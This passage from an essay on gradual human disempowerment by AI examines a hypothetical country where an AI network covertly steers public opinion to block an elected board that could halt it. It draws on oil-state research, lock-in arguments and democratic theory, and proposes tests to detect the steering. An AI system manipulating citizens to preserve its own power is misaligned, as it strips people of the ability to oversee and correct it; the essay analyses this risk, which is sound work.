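The argument assumes that AI systems will eventually do almost all work better or more cheaply than people. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but these systems would compete for the new tasks too. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing. People who expected automation would also have less reason to learn a profession, which would make automation even more attractive.

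Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. People could therefore be getting richer just before their bargaining power disappeared. After that, a strike would stop very little, and a boycott would hardly hurt companies that sold mainly to other automated companies.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs needed someone to pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated.

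In government, AI profits could replace wages as the main source of tax revenue. Automated surveillance and policing could predict protests and break them up without officers who might refuse. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, and ministers might ask them what to pass and even what the existing law is. Such a system could have produced the narrow reading of the law on the elected board, without any official deciding to defeat it.

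Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions would correct failing ones, because institutions can damage one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen a comfortable income. The citizens would then rely on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need them for revenue.

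This can happen without a conspiracy or an AI system that seeks power. It could also explain why the public gets its way on parks but not on the network, which has been hard to explain without assuming a ruler. Parks cost an automated state little. A board with the power to halt the network would disrupt every ministry and company that relied on it, so they would all have ordinary reasons to resist creating one.

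### Prosperity without influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but decisions depend less and less on what voters want. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

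Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They live under laws they cannot understand, and the state may treat them as a nuisance or a threat. This society would be harsher than a soft dictatorship because its people would also lose their personal freedom. The imagined country closely matches relative disempowerment.

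*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI systems, offers a more optimistic political forecast, in which people keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The imagined citizens legally have all three powers, and one failed law does not prove them useless. Parliament could replace the head of the agency, write a clearer law or hire another supplier. In most of today's democracies, at least one of these steps would probably work. They would all fail if the government could not run without the network, for example because nobody knew how to pay next month's pensions without it.

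*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how a government might get into that position. Officials come to regard human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI systems. People then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and eventually the ability to challenge them. A government could interrupt this process early by keeping trained staff in practice, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But it would be paying for skills it seldom used, and a government trying to save money might well cut that spending.

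### What oil states show

Nobody has observed a state that runs on AI, but some governments have long had little need for their citizens' taxes. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that relies largely on income from outside its domestic economy, such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a precedent for AI-funded states, as does *Position* (2026), which supports taxing the text that AI models process. *Position* argues that governments living on AI revenue would lose their incentive to look after citizens.

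One argument is that a government that taxes people has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, and that taxpayers want a say in how it spends their money. A government that sells oil can avoid this bargain and buy support with jobs and subsidies.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the claim in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for the explanation based on low taxes and generous spending, and for two others: that oil pays for stronger security forces, and that it brings wealth without the education and new occupations that usually accompany it.

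Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They compared each country with its own past, using records from as far back as 1800, because oil states might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made countries less democratic in the long run. In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept most of the profit.

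Individual countries don't follow a simple rule either. Norway was already a democracy with broad taxation when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, yet they elected an often combative parliament from 1963, with interruptions, until the emir suspended it in 2024. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without creating an elected legislature, so taxation does not reliably bring representation.

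There is fairly good evidence that oil money has helped existing autocracies survive since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies, which would be a closer precedent for the imagined country. Venezuela is the most obvious candidate, but it had been an oil-rich democracy for about forty years before Hugo Chávez took office.

The dispute over the 1970s matters for AI because it suggests that the effect depends on who receives the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an automated British economy in which the lasting surplus consists of licence fees for AI systems. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost none of this surplus because companies deduct the fees as a cost, and a robot tax misses it too. Without a levy on AI revenue, Britain would resemble an oil state before nationalisation, with much of the profit going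 abroad. The government would then have less money rather than more independence, and the companies that owned the AI systems would gain most of the power.

AI could also reduce a state's dependence on its people more than oil does. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but rentier states still need soldiers, officials and police, even if they recruit some of them abroad. AI might replace those people as well.

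### Seven threats to the link between people and government

Institutions could lose touch with the public long before AI replaces most workers. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats government as a loop that processes information. People provide input through votes, petitions, lawsuits and protests. Legislatures, courts and agencies turn that input into decisions, then give feedback by announcing and explaining them, so that people can respond with new input. The loop works only if each stage influences the next.

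The draft describes seven ways in which AI could weaken it.

| Part of the loop | Threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Public beliefs | Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ideas |
| Public beliefs | Belief reinforcement | Assistants agree with their users, whose opinions become harder to change |
| Processing | Congested bureaucracy | AI makes submissions so cheap that officials receive more than they can read |
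| Processing | Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it |
| Accountability | Unauditable authority | Nobody can establish why an AI system reached its decisions |
| Accountability | Normative centralization | A government that buys a model also imports its developer's values |
| The whole loop | Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI suppliers more |

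People can overwhelm an institution without lying. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County, in Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. They didn't need AI, but it would make such campaigns far easier. Officials also tend to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows the subject, but software can write one for someone who does neither. An agency could respond by charging fees or requiring complicated forms, but this would exclude people with little time or money. If it used AI to sort the letters, the sorting system would determine whom officials heard.

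Unauditable authority is closer to what happened to the law on the elected board. A court can cross-examine an official and compare her answers with other evidence. An AI system can also explain its decisions, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations may not reflect how it reached them. The system may also decide millions of cases, far more than courts could review, and trade secrecy may prevent outsiders from examining it. Citizens who asked why their law had no effect might never find a person or rule responsible.

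The last threat involves the four kinds of power that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished: economic, ideological, military and political. In the past, people who lost one kind could often fall back on another, as when workers without a vote went on strike. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI could weaken people's position in all four at once.

The draft argues that all seven threats are already visible to some degree, but several of its cases show institutions under strain rather than a public that has lost control. In January 2024, for instance, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice that told them to stay home, and investigators in several states traced the source. The draft's main addition to the gradual disempowerment argument is identifying failures that can occur without full automation. Some would remain even if every AI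 system were honest and helpful, because a perfectly honest assistant makes it easy to send an agency more letters than it can handle.

### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, but real societies also have negative feedback, which slows or reverses a trend. People interpret what happens to them, form movements and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise.

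He also thinks a single worldwide outcome is unlikely because countries have different laws and institutions. Within a country, people whose living depends on the AI industry could come into open conflict with people who have lost their jobs to it. Some may resist because of what psychologists call reactance, the tendency to try to restore a freedom that people believe someone is taking away. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

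The criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest, but they say little about how organised conflict might change the outcome. They do not seem to have published a reply, although their paper suggests one. If some countries restrain AI to protect their citizens' influence, other countries may overtake them, and the most powerful states could be those whose people have the least control.

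Resistance can also fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

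His argument is strongest during the transition, when people are visibly losing jobs and can still organise. It is weaker once a soft dictatorship exists, because comfortable people have fewer grievances, reactance depends on noticing a threat, and people have to find one another before they can organise. The argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that the path into soft dictatorship would be smooth, but less reason to expect that people would get out of one.

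### What has ended past dictatorships

The economist Bryan Caplan studied how long totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of life, could last. In a passage that Econlib (2005) reprinted, he notes that Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and asks whether such states are inherently short-lived or were merely unlucky. He considers succession the key to their survival. After Mao died, for example, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. A regime can try to choose loyal successors, but while freer and richer countries exist, future leaders will see them and may lose faith in their own system.

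80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of totalitarian regimes' collapse. Economic crises and defections have ended other dictatorships. Advanced AI might affect each of these causes.

| Cause | Example | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Franco's chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, let Spain hold free elections in 1977 | An AI system need not die, and could preserve its founder's aims |
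| Defection | Romanian soldiers joined the protesters in December 1989 | Automated forces might obey whoever controlled them |
| Economic failure | Suharto resigned in 1998 during Indonesia's financial crisis | An automated economy might keep growing without the public's cooperation |
| Foreign example | Soviet leaders of the 1980s could see that the West was richer | Assistants could influence what citizens and officials learned about other countries |
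| Defeat in war | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | Better weapons might protect the regime, but rivals could have them too |

The example of other countries has affected rulers and subjects differently. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with their government than those who could not, perhaps because the programmes entertained them. A soft dictatorship might therefore be able to keep its borders and media open, as the imagined country does. Officials who admired a foreign system would threaten it more than viewers who enjoyed foreign programmes.

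### How long it could last

A regime that removed only a few of these dangers would still be unlikely to stay in power for very long. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of ending in any given year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI lowers the yearly risk to 2 per cent, that chance rises to only 13 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk must fall to about 0.1 per cent.

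*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could make the risk far lower than that. A human successor may misunderstand the founder or disagree with him, but a computer can store a detailed description of his aims, copy it exactly and check the copies against one another for errors. AI-based institutions could then pursue those aims competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. To have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk below one in a million. The paper claims that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

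Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and his estimate concerns a much harsher regime than a soft dictatorship.

Under one definition in *What is lock-in*, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time. Riedel's stricter definition requires a single AGI authority at the top of the world order, with unchanging values. The imagined country does not meet Riedel's definition, but it could meet the looser one, because its citizens could remain powerless long after the people who run the network die, quarrel or change their aims.

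A rival network is one of several things that could still bring the arrangement down, because it would gain users by exposing the first network's manipulation. Competition would help citizens less with the elected board, because both networks would have reason to oppose it.

Other countries could also defeat or outcompete the regime. In the past, states that needed willing soldiers and skilled workers had a reason to give people rights. If AI replaced both, competition could favour states that involved people less. A foreign victory might only replace one network with another. The Allies restored self-government in West Germany after 1945, but they were democracies and intended to do so.

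The steering power could also damage itself. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist, the government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. A network that influences what people think of it risks a similar mistake, because it suppresses the criticism that would reveal its errors. It would still get honest information about subjects where it leaves opinion alone, such as parks and pensions. But a slow, harmful fault in the network itself could spread to almost every household before anyone who could fix it found out.

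### Whether personal freedom would survive

A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect their freedom, but it may also have less reason to take it away. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler who did not want to change people, and did not need them to work or fight, could leave them largely alone.

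But citizens would have few means of holding the ruler to this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments would lose less by withdrawing civil liberties from people who contributed little in tax or labour. Relative disempowerment could also become absolute, because people use land and energy that AI systems might use more profitably. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people consumed only what they do now, they would need about 1 per cent of its output. A slightly generous ruler could easily afford that, but companies or states in fierce competition might not be able to if rivals that spent nothing on people kept gaining on them.

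Rulers would have less reason to restrict some freedoms than others. A ruler loses nothing when a nurse takes up boatbuilding or marries whom she likes, but the freedom to meet, publish and organize could help citizens regain control. In Saudi Arabia, the government has widened personal freedom while punishing people who campaigned for it. In June 2018, it lifted its ban on women driving, a few weeks after arresting several of the women who had demanded that right.

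## Whether a contented people has lost anything

Suppose the network never interferes with the citizens' private lives. They keep their jobs, marriages and religions, and they never learn why the elected board always fails. There are respectable reasons to think they have lost very little.

### One vote among millions

A voter in a large democracy has hardly any power to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Someone who gave up that chance for a slightly better job would seem to be better off.

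In *Rule Over None* (2014), Kolodny separates two things people might want from politics. They have influence if their judgements affect a decision, and correspondence if the decision matches their judgements. A voter on the losing side has only influence, while the subjects of a despot who happens to share their views have only correspondence. If correspondence is what matters, the imagined citizens lose something only in the decades when they want the board and don't get it.

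Kolodny instead thinks democracy matters because it helps make citizens one another's equals. But on this view they have a complaint only if another person stands above them, as the owner of a firm that ran the network might. If nobody runs it, the citizens are equally powerless, and it is hard to see whose inferiors they are.

People without power can also be secure. Each of us is already helpless against everyone else combined, but the law protects us. Retired people live on savings and pensions although few employers need their work. European aristocrats lost much of their political power as their countries industrialised, and many of their descendants lived longer and more comfortably than their ancestors had. A whole people could perhaps lose power in the same way and still live securely and comfortably.

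Pensioners vote, and so do younger people who expect to become pensioners. The aristocrats' descendants relied on laws that millions of other people also needed. In a soft dictatorship, however, everyone is in the weak position at once, so no one who depends on the law is strong enough to uphold it. The rulers could change its protections when they became inconvenient, as people do with the laws that protect animals.

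The argument from one vote also leaves out most of a vote's value, which goes to other people. Suppose that electing the better of two candidates would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, or $300 billion in total. A one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $5,000. Almost none of that goes to the voter, so she may reasonably stay at home, but her vote still has real value to the country. If no number of votes could change the result, the country loses the chance to gain the whole $300 billion.

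### Whether peoples ever ruled themselves

Perhaps the public never had this power. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that politicians manufacture the will of the people much as advertisers manufacture demand, which makes it "the product and not the motive power of the political process". He thought people reason worse about politics than about their own affairs, where they soon feel the results of a mistake. He therefore defined democracy as a system in which leaders gain the power to decide by competing for votes. The imagined country has such a competition, so it meets his definition unless being unable to interfere with the network means the winners have not really gained the power to decide.

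In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels collected decades of evidence for a similar view, that most voters know little about policy, take many of their opinions from their party or social group, and punish governments for events that no government controls. In their best-known example, they estimated that shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 reduced President Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined many more attacks and elections and found little sign of such an effect, but the evidence that voters know little is much stronger than the evidence about shark attacks.

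Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whose preferences predict American policy, using 1,779 proposals that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. In their statistical model, the preferences of people with average incomes had an estimated effect of 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate was 0.76 for affluent people, meaning those richer than 90 per cent of the population, and 0.56 for organised interest groups. The chance of adoption rose from about 18 per cent when one in five affluent people supported a proposal to about 45 per cent when four in five did.

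Other researchers disputed what this meant. The two income groups usually wanted the same things, which makes their effects hard to separate. Omar Bashir's simulations suggested that the method could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page accepted that average citizens often get what they want, but argued that this happens because richer people want it too, which in Kolodny's terms is correspondence without influence.

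The public does sometimes prevail. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw found that policy in the American states responded to public opinion between 1936 and 2014, though slowly. In 1993, 54 per cent of New Zealand's voters chose a new electoral system that most leaders of both main parties opposed. In the imagined country, a vote like that never succeeds where the network has a stake, so its citizens have lost the occasional victory over people more powerful than themselves. They have lost less than they might think, because critics of democracy can show that real peoples have much less control than schoolbooks suggest.

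Lovett (2020) draws a gloomier conclusion from the same research. If citizens are as ignorant, irrational and malleable as many political scientists believe, they don't know what their choices will lead to, and other people influence those choices in objectionable ways. In that case they already miss out on much of what makes self-government valuable. A defender of the network could argue that most people never had what it takes away. But better schools and newspapers might reduce these failings in a democracy, while the network benefits from them.

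### A better ruler

The philosopher Jason Brennan treats democracy as a tool and would replace it if another tool worked better. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares the electorate to a jury. Citizens can object when ill-informed voters impose bad policies on them, just as a defendant can object if the jurors ignored the evidence. He suggests experimenting with systems that give knowledgeable people more power, for example by requiring voters to pass an exam. He also describes surveying people's preferences, backgrounds and political knowledge so that statisticians can estimate what the public would want if it were fully informed. An AI system could do this every day.

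Getting rid of the network could lead to more deaths. In a country of thirty million, about 300,000 people might die each year. If the network's policies prevented a tenth of those deaths, getting rid of it would result in 30,000 more a year. Few people would accept that in exchange for an elected board, and those who would might find it hard to justify to the families of the dead.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the word "epistocracy" for superior rule by the wise. To understand how strong its challenge to democracy is, he recommends taking seriously the possibility that it has no answer. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he answers that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. For example, we may all agree that a doctor knows best what we should eat without thinking that she has the right to lock our fridges.

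Another problem is making sure that the ruler is good and stays good. *All Watched Over* discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who raised it as one uncertain possibility, that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. The essay argues that the United States, whose presidents were not all saints or geniuses, has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, and that a well-behaved AI model is no substitute for them. It also warns that real dangers can be a pretext for taking away freedom, as in the McCarthy years, when there really were Soviet spies. In the imagined country, citizens would probably learn about the 30,000 saved lives from the network itself.

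In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl (2022) accept that an autocracy could have better consequences than a democracy. They imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that turns information about current social conditions into perfectly just laws. They agree that an unjust society would have strong reasons to replace its parliament with the algorithm, but think it would lose something valuable by doing so. The citizens would all be equally powerless, and nobody would dominate them, since an algorithm is not a person. So if there is a loss, theories based only on equality or domination cannot explain it.

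Some philosophers find this example too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl reply that people have long made the same complaint about constitutions, which let the dead govern the living. Kolodny thinks a rigid constitution is objectionable only if it has bad effects. Neither side can prove its intuition, but the example shows that one can believe the people have lost something and still accept the bargain.

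### Institutions of one's own

Colonial rule is a more realistic test. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why it was right to end it. The abuses are enough to condemn King Leopold's Congo, where up to half of the inhabitants died. But from the late nineteenth century, reformers tried to rid the colonies of practices such as forced labour, and in 1919 the League of Nations set up a system meant to make colonial powers govern in the interest of the population. Even if a reformed colony had protected everyone's basic rights, most people would say that its subjects still had an objection to foreign rule.

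Stilz's explanation is that people want to be "makers" of institutions, who decide with others how to order their common life, as well as "takers", who receive the benefits of institutions. Colonial subjects could not affirm the institutions that their rulers imposed on them because they could not see those institutions as a shared project.

The imagined citizens affirm their institutions, or at least tell pollsters that they do. Stilz thinks that people who can vote and are treated justly but feel persistently alienated have a weaker claim to self-determination than people who suffer abuse. Citizens who are not even alienated might appear to have no claim at all. Extending her view to them requires saying that affirmation counts only if it comes from people's own judgement. A citizen who would disown her boredom with the board if she learned how the network produced it has not really affirmed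 the present system.

Lovett and Zuehl build this requirement into their theory. They think self-government is valuable for the same reason as choosing one's own career or spouse, which is that people want to author their own lives. Millions of citizens can jointly author a national policy, though none can do so alone. People have a joint intention if each aims at something they will do together, each plans to contribute in a way that fits with the others' plans, and most are willing to do their part if enough of the others do. They are joint authors of the result if this intention brings it about. A couple who decide to paint their house blue, and then do it, are joint authors of its colour.

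People author a result only if they help to cause it, have decent alternatives, and hold convictions that are not the product of manipulation. Liking the result is not enough. In one of Lovett and Zuehl's examples, which is very close to soft dictatorship, voters elect a right-wing party, but a foreign power would have staged a coup if they had chosen the Communists. The voters get the government they want, yet their authorship is impaired because they could not have had another. The network's power over the board is like the foreign government's, except that the network intervenes before the vote.

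This also gives them an answer to the argument from one vote. They hold that a person's authorship of a policy depends on how much the shared intention influenced it, and is not proportional to her individual influence. An intention that millions of people share may influence a policy a great deal. Someone might object that, by this reasoning, a woman would lose no autonomy if the whole country voted on whom she should marry. Lovett and Zuehl reply that she would often lose the vote, and that even when she won she could easily have lost. Their reply explains only part of what is wrong, since most people would resent the vote even if it always went their way. In a footnote, they allow that there may be more to say.

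Lovett and Zuehl's theory also implies that people who always lose votes, or never take part in politics, enjoy little self-government in a democracy. A soft dictatorship would take little from them that they now enjoy, but it would take away their chance of enjoying self-government later. Lovett and Zuehl think we can owe people that chance even if they would use it badly, just as parents should let grown children make their own decisions.

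In *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy* (2021), James Wilson argues that when I shape the context in which you choose, I partly direct your will, and this gives you a claim to authority over the terms on which I do it. People in a society constantly shape one another's choices, so each has an equal claim. The network shapes almost everyone's choices, but no citizen has a say in how it does so. On Wilson's view, a contented citizen therefore has the same complaint as an angry one, whether or not either of them enjoys politics.

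### What taking part does to people

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill considered the old claim that a good despot would be the best ruler of all. Such a despot would need "superhuman mental activity" and would manage all the affairs of a "mentally passive people". Mill thought that people with no say in public matters have little reason to think about them, and that their minds and sympathies shrink as a result. Those who serve on a jury or hold a local office learn to weigh interests besides their own. He did not think participation had to be equal, and he wanted educated people to have extra votes.

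Nobody has tested this on a whole people, but juries offer some evidence. John Gastil and colleagues compared American court records with voting records and found that people who had seldom voted before were more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal case. Taking part seems to encourage people to take part again. It is much harder to measure whether it makes them wiser or more generous.

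The imagined citizens are also less passive than Mill's. They decide on school hours and parks, and they can develop their abilities in science, business or boatbuilding. They get no real practice in judging how much power the network should have, which may be the most important question their country faces. But a typical voter in a democracy today spends very little time on such questions either, so Mill's argument is stronger against a society that discourages all public activity than against this one.

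### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every past society did something terrible, such as keeping slaves, that most of its members failed to recognise as wrong. He thought our own society is probably doing so too. If he is right, people need to be able to change their values and then their institutions. The imagined citizens can do this only where the network allows it.

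Losing the ability to correct mistaken values matters more the longer the arrangement lasts. Suppose a society has a 10 per cent chance in each century of adopting a seriously mistaken value. If nobody can correct such mistakes, the chance that it is living under at least one after 1,000 years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. After 5,000 years it is more than 99 per cent. If people correct each mistake after about 50 years, the society spends only about 5 per cent of its time under one, however long it lasts.

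Majorities can also delay moral progress. In 1967, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining American bans on interracial marriage. A year later, Gallup found that 73 per cent of Americans disapproved of such marriages and 20 per cent approved. An unelected body was ahead of the public, and an AI system might be further ahead. But the judges were independent of the legislators who had passed the bans. No independent critic could act against the network, so it would have to find its own mistakes, and it would be least likely to find a mistake about its right to steer people.

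This argument does not depend on valuing self-government for its own sake, so someone like Brennan, who judges governments by their results, should take it seriously. It seems harder to answer than the arguments from authorship or character, but it matters much less if the arrangement is likely to end within a generation or two.

### The experience machine

Several of these arguments assume that people can lose something without feeling any worse. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. He thought we would have good reason to refuse to use it, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with something real.

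The example applies only partly to a people. The imagined citizens build real boats and raise real children. Their main illusion is that they and their fellow citizens govern the country. A people also has no experiences apart from those of its members, so any loss has to be a loss to individuals. Lovett and Zuehl reject theories that treat The People as a single agent for a similar reason, which is that it is hard to connect that agent's autonomy with the interests of actual citizens. Someone who cares about public life and has worked for a party for thirty years loses a great deal if her work could never have succeeded. A citizen who has never thought about politics is more like someone who is wrong about who owns a football club she doesn't follow.

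Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced by her own efforts. A benevolent ruler who gives the public exactly what it would have chosen is a result machine for a whole people. Nozick found it most disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. The same can fairly be said of a network that makes a country's largest decisions, and perhaps of an assistant that drafts its user's letters.

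People may refuse the experience machine partly because they prefer whatever they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the example by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners, 87 per cent chose to stay, compared with 46 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives and 50 per cent of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco. The imagined citizens might likewise vote to keep the network after learning the truth. Such a vote would show that they preferred to keep living as they do, but they might still think that they had lost something.

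### A people that chose it

In a hypothetical country, citizens debate the network honestly for a year before it exists. They all know that it will steer their opinions on a few subjects, including its own powers, and that they will not notice. They also have good reason to expect longer and richer lives, and sixty per cent vote for it.

If the citizens have agreed to be steered, the complaint that nobody authorised the steering no longer applies. But Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. The citizens give up much less than a slave, since they keep their private lives, but they do the same thing on the few subjects they hand over.

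Real peoples have knowingly given power away. In 2003, Liechtenstein's voters strengthened their ruling prince's powers, and in 2012, 76 per cent voted against limiting his veto. Their constitution also lets them vote to abolish the monarchy. Lovett and Zuehl describe small societies in which elders make the decisions but need the community's support to stay in charge. They think the members of such a society jointly author this arrangement, though not the elders' decisions.

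Newfoundland's legislature gave up self-government in 1933, when the country could not pay its debts, and a commission appointed by London took over. In June 1948, voters could choose between keeping the commission, returning to self-government and joining Canada. Only 14 per cent voted to keep the commission. The others may have had economic reasons for rejecting it, and the country joined Canada after a second vote. But voters got to choose again how they would be governed, and the commission did not decide what they read before they voted.

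The citizens who approved the network cannot make another informed choice about its powers, because it will influence any later vote on them. They could have kept that ability by insisting on independent news, an independent vote count and a government that can run without the network. A country that kept all these safeguards working would not be a soft dictatorship, however much it delegated to the network. An informed choice can therefore justify a great deal of delegation, but the case that is easiest to defend, in which citizens keep these safeguards, falls outside the scenario.

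Supporters might reply that binding oneself can be sensible. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. They untied him afterwards, but the network has no instructions to release anyone. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democratic government, but that restriction protects later voters' power to decide.

Time weakens the original consent in any case. Suppose adult life lasts 65 years, there are equal numbers of people at every adult age, and support for the network did not depend on age. After 11 years, the people who voted for it make up less than half of the electorate, and after 65 years they are all dead. Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that a constitution should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) interprets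 Stilz as holding that political authority needs people's actual consent, not just hypothetical consent, and criticises her for applying this principle inconsistently. If the principle is right, nobody can consent on behalf of grandchildren who will be adults with their own judgements.

But nobody consents to the constitution they are born under. The philosopher David Hume compared subjects who supposedly consent to their government by staying in the country to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Young New Zealanders inherited an electoral system that their parents or grandparents chose, but they have no obvious grievance, because they can campaign to replace it. The network's first supporters would leave their grandchildren no such means. The grandchildren would probably also be content, so they might never ask for it.

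## How a society could detect the loss and guard against it

The imagined country lacks the usual signs of dictatorship. Most people say they are free, elections take place on time with an honest count, and anyone may publicly call the network a disgrace, just as in a healthy democracy. To tell the two apart, investigators must test separately for each of the four conditions of collective self-determination: judgement, coordination, decision and control.

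### Do opinions hold up after discussion?

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them briefing material that people on different sides of the issue have checked. The participants spend a few days discussing the issue in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another, then answer the same survey again. A control group that does not deliberate shows how far opinion would have moved anyway.

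In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought about 520 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend of discussion. Beforehand, 79 per cent of the Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live and work in the United States. Afterwards, 40 per cent did. This drop does not show that anyone had manipulated these voters, because people also change their minds when they think hard about a subject for the first time.

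Comparing topics would help to distinguish steering from ordinary ignorance. Suppose the imagined citizens know equally little about pensions, school hours and the elected board. If deliberation moves their opinion by 5 points on pensions, 6 on school hours and 35 on the board, something has probably been influencing what people think about the board. Investigators should compare many topics, because opinion on any one may shift unusually for reasons other than steering.

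The poll can reveal only influences that a few days of argument can undo. People who have heard one side for forty years might keep their opinions after reading the other side, as participants in the writing experiments did after a warning. The experts and moderators have assistants too, so they may have been influenced as well. If nobody in the country has ever made a good case for the board, the organisers may not have one to put in the briefing.

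### Can a new group find its members?

To test whether people can still coordinate, investigators could start some groups themselves. They would first use anonymous, face-to-face interviews to find several causes with equal support, only some of which threaten the network. They would then give a few ordinary supporters of each cause the same small budget and record how long they take to recruit 1,000 members, hold a meeting and agree on a demand. King, Pan and Roberts used a similar method when they submitted their own posts to Chinese websites. If the bus-lane campaign recruits 1,000 members in a month and the campaign for the board never does, something is probably keeping the board's supporters apart.

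This test would miss a power that waits until a movement is large before obstructing it. The network could ignore groups of 1,000 and obstruct only those approaching 100,000, since a movement can stall when a few people fail to hear about the others. The test would also miss a power that lets people organise but does not let them win. Poland's Solidarity union would have passed easily, with about ten million members within roughly a year of its founding in 1980, but the government imposed martial law in December 1981 and later banned the union.

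### Would policy follow a change of opinion?

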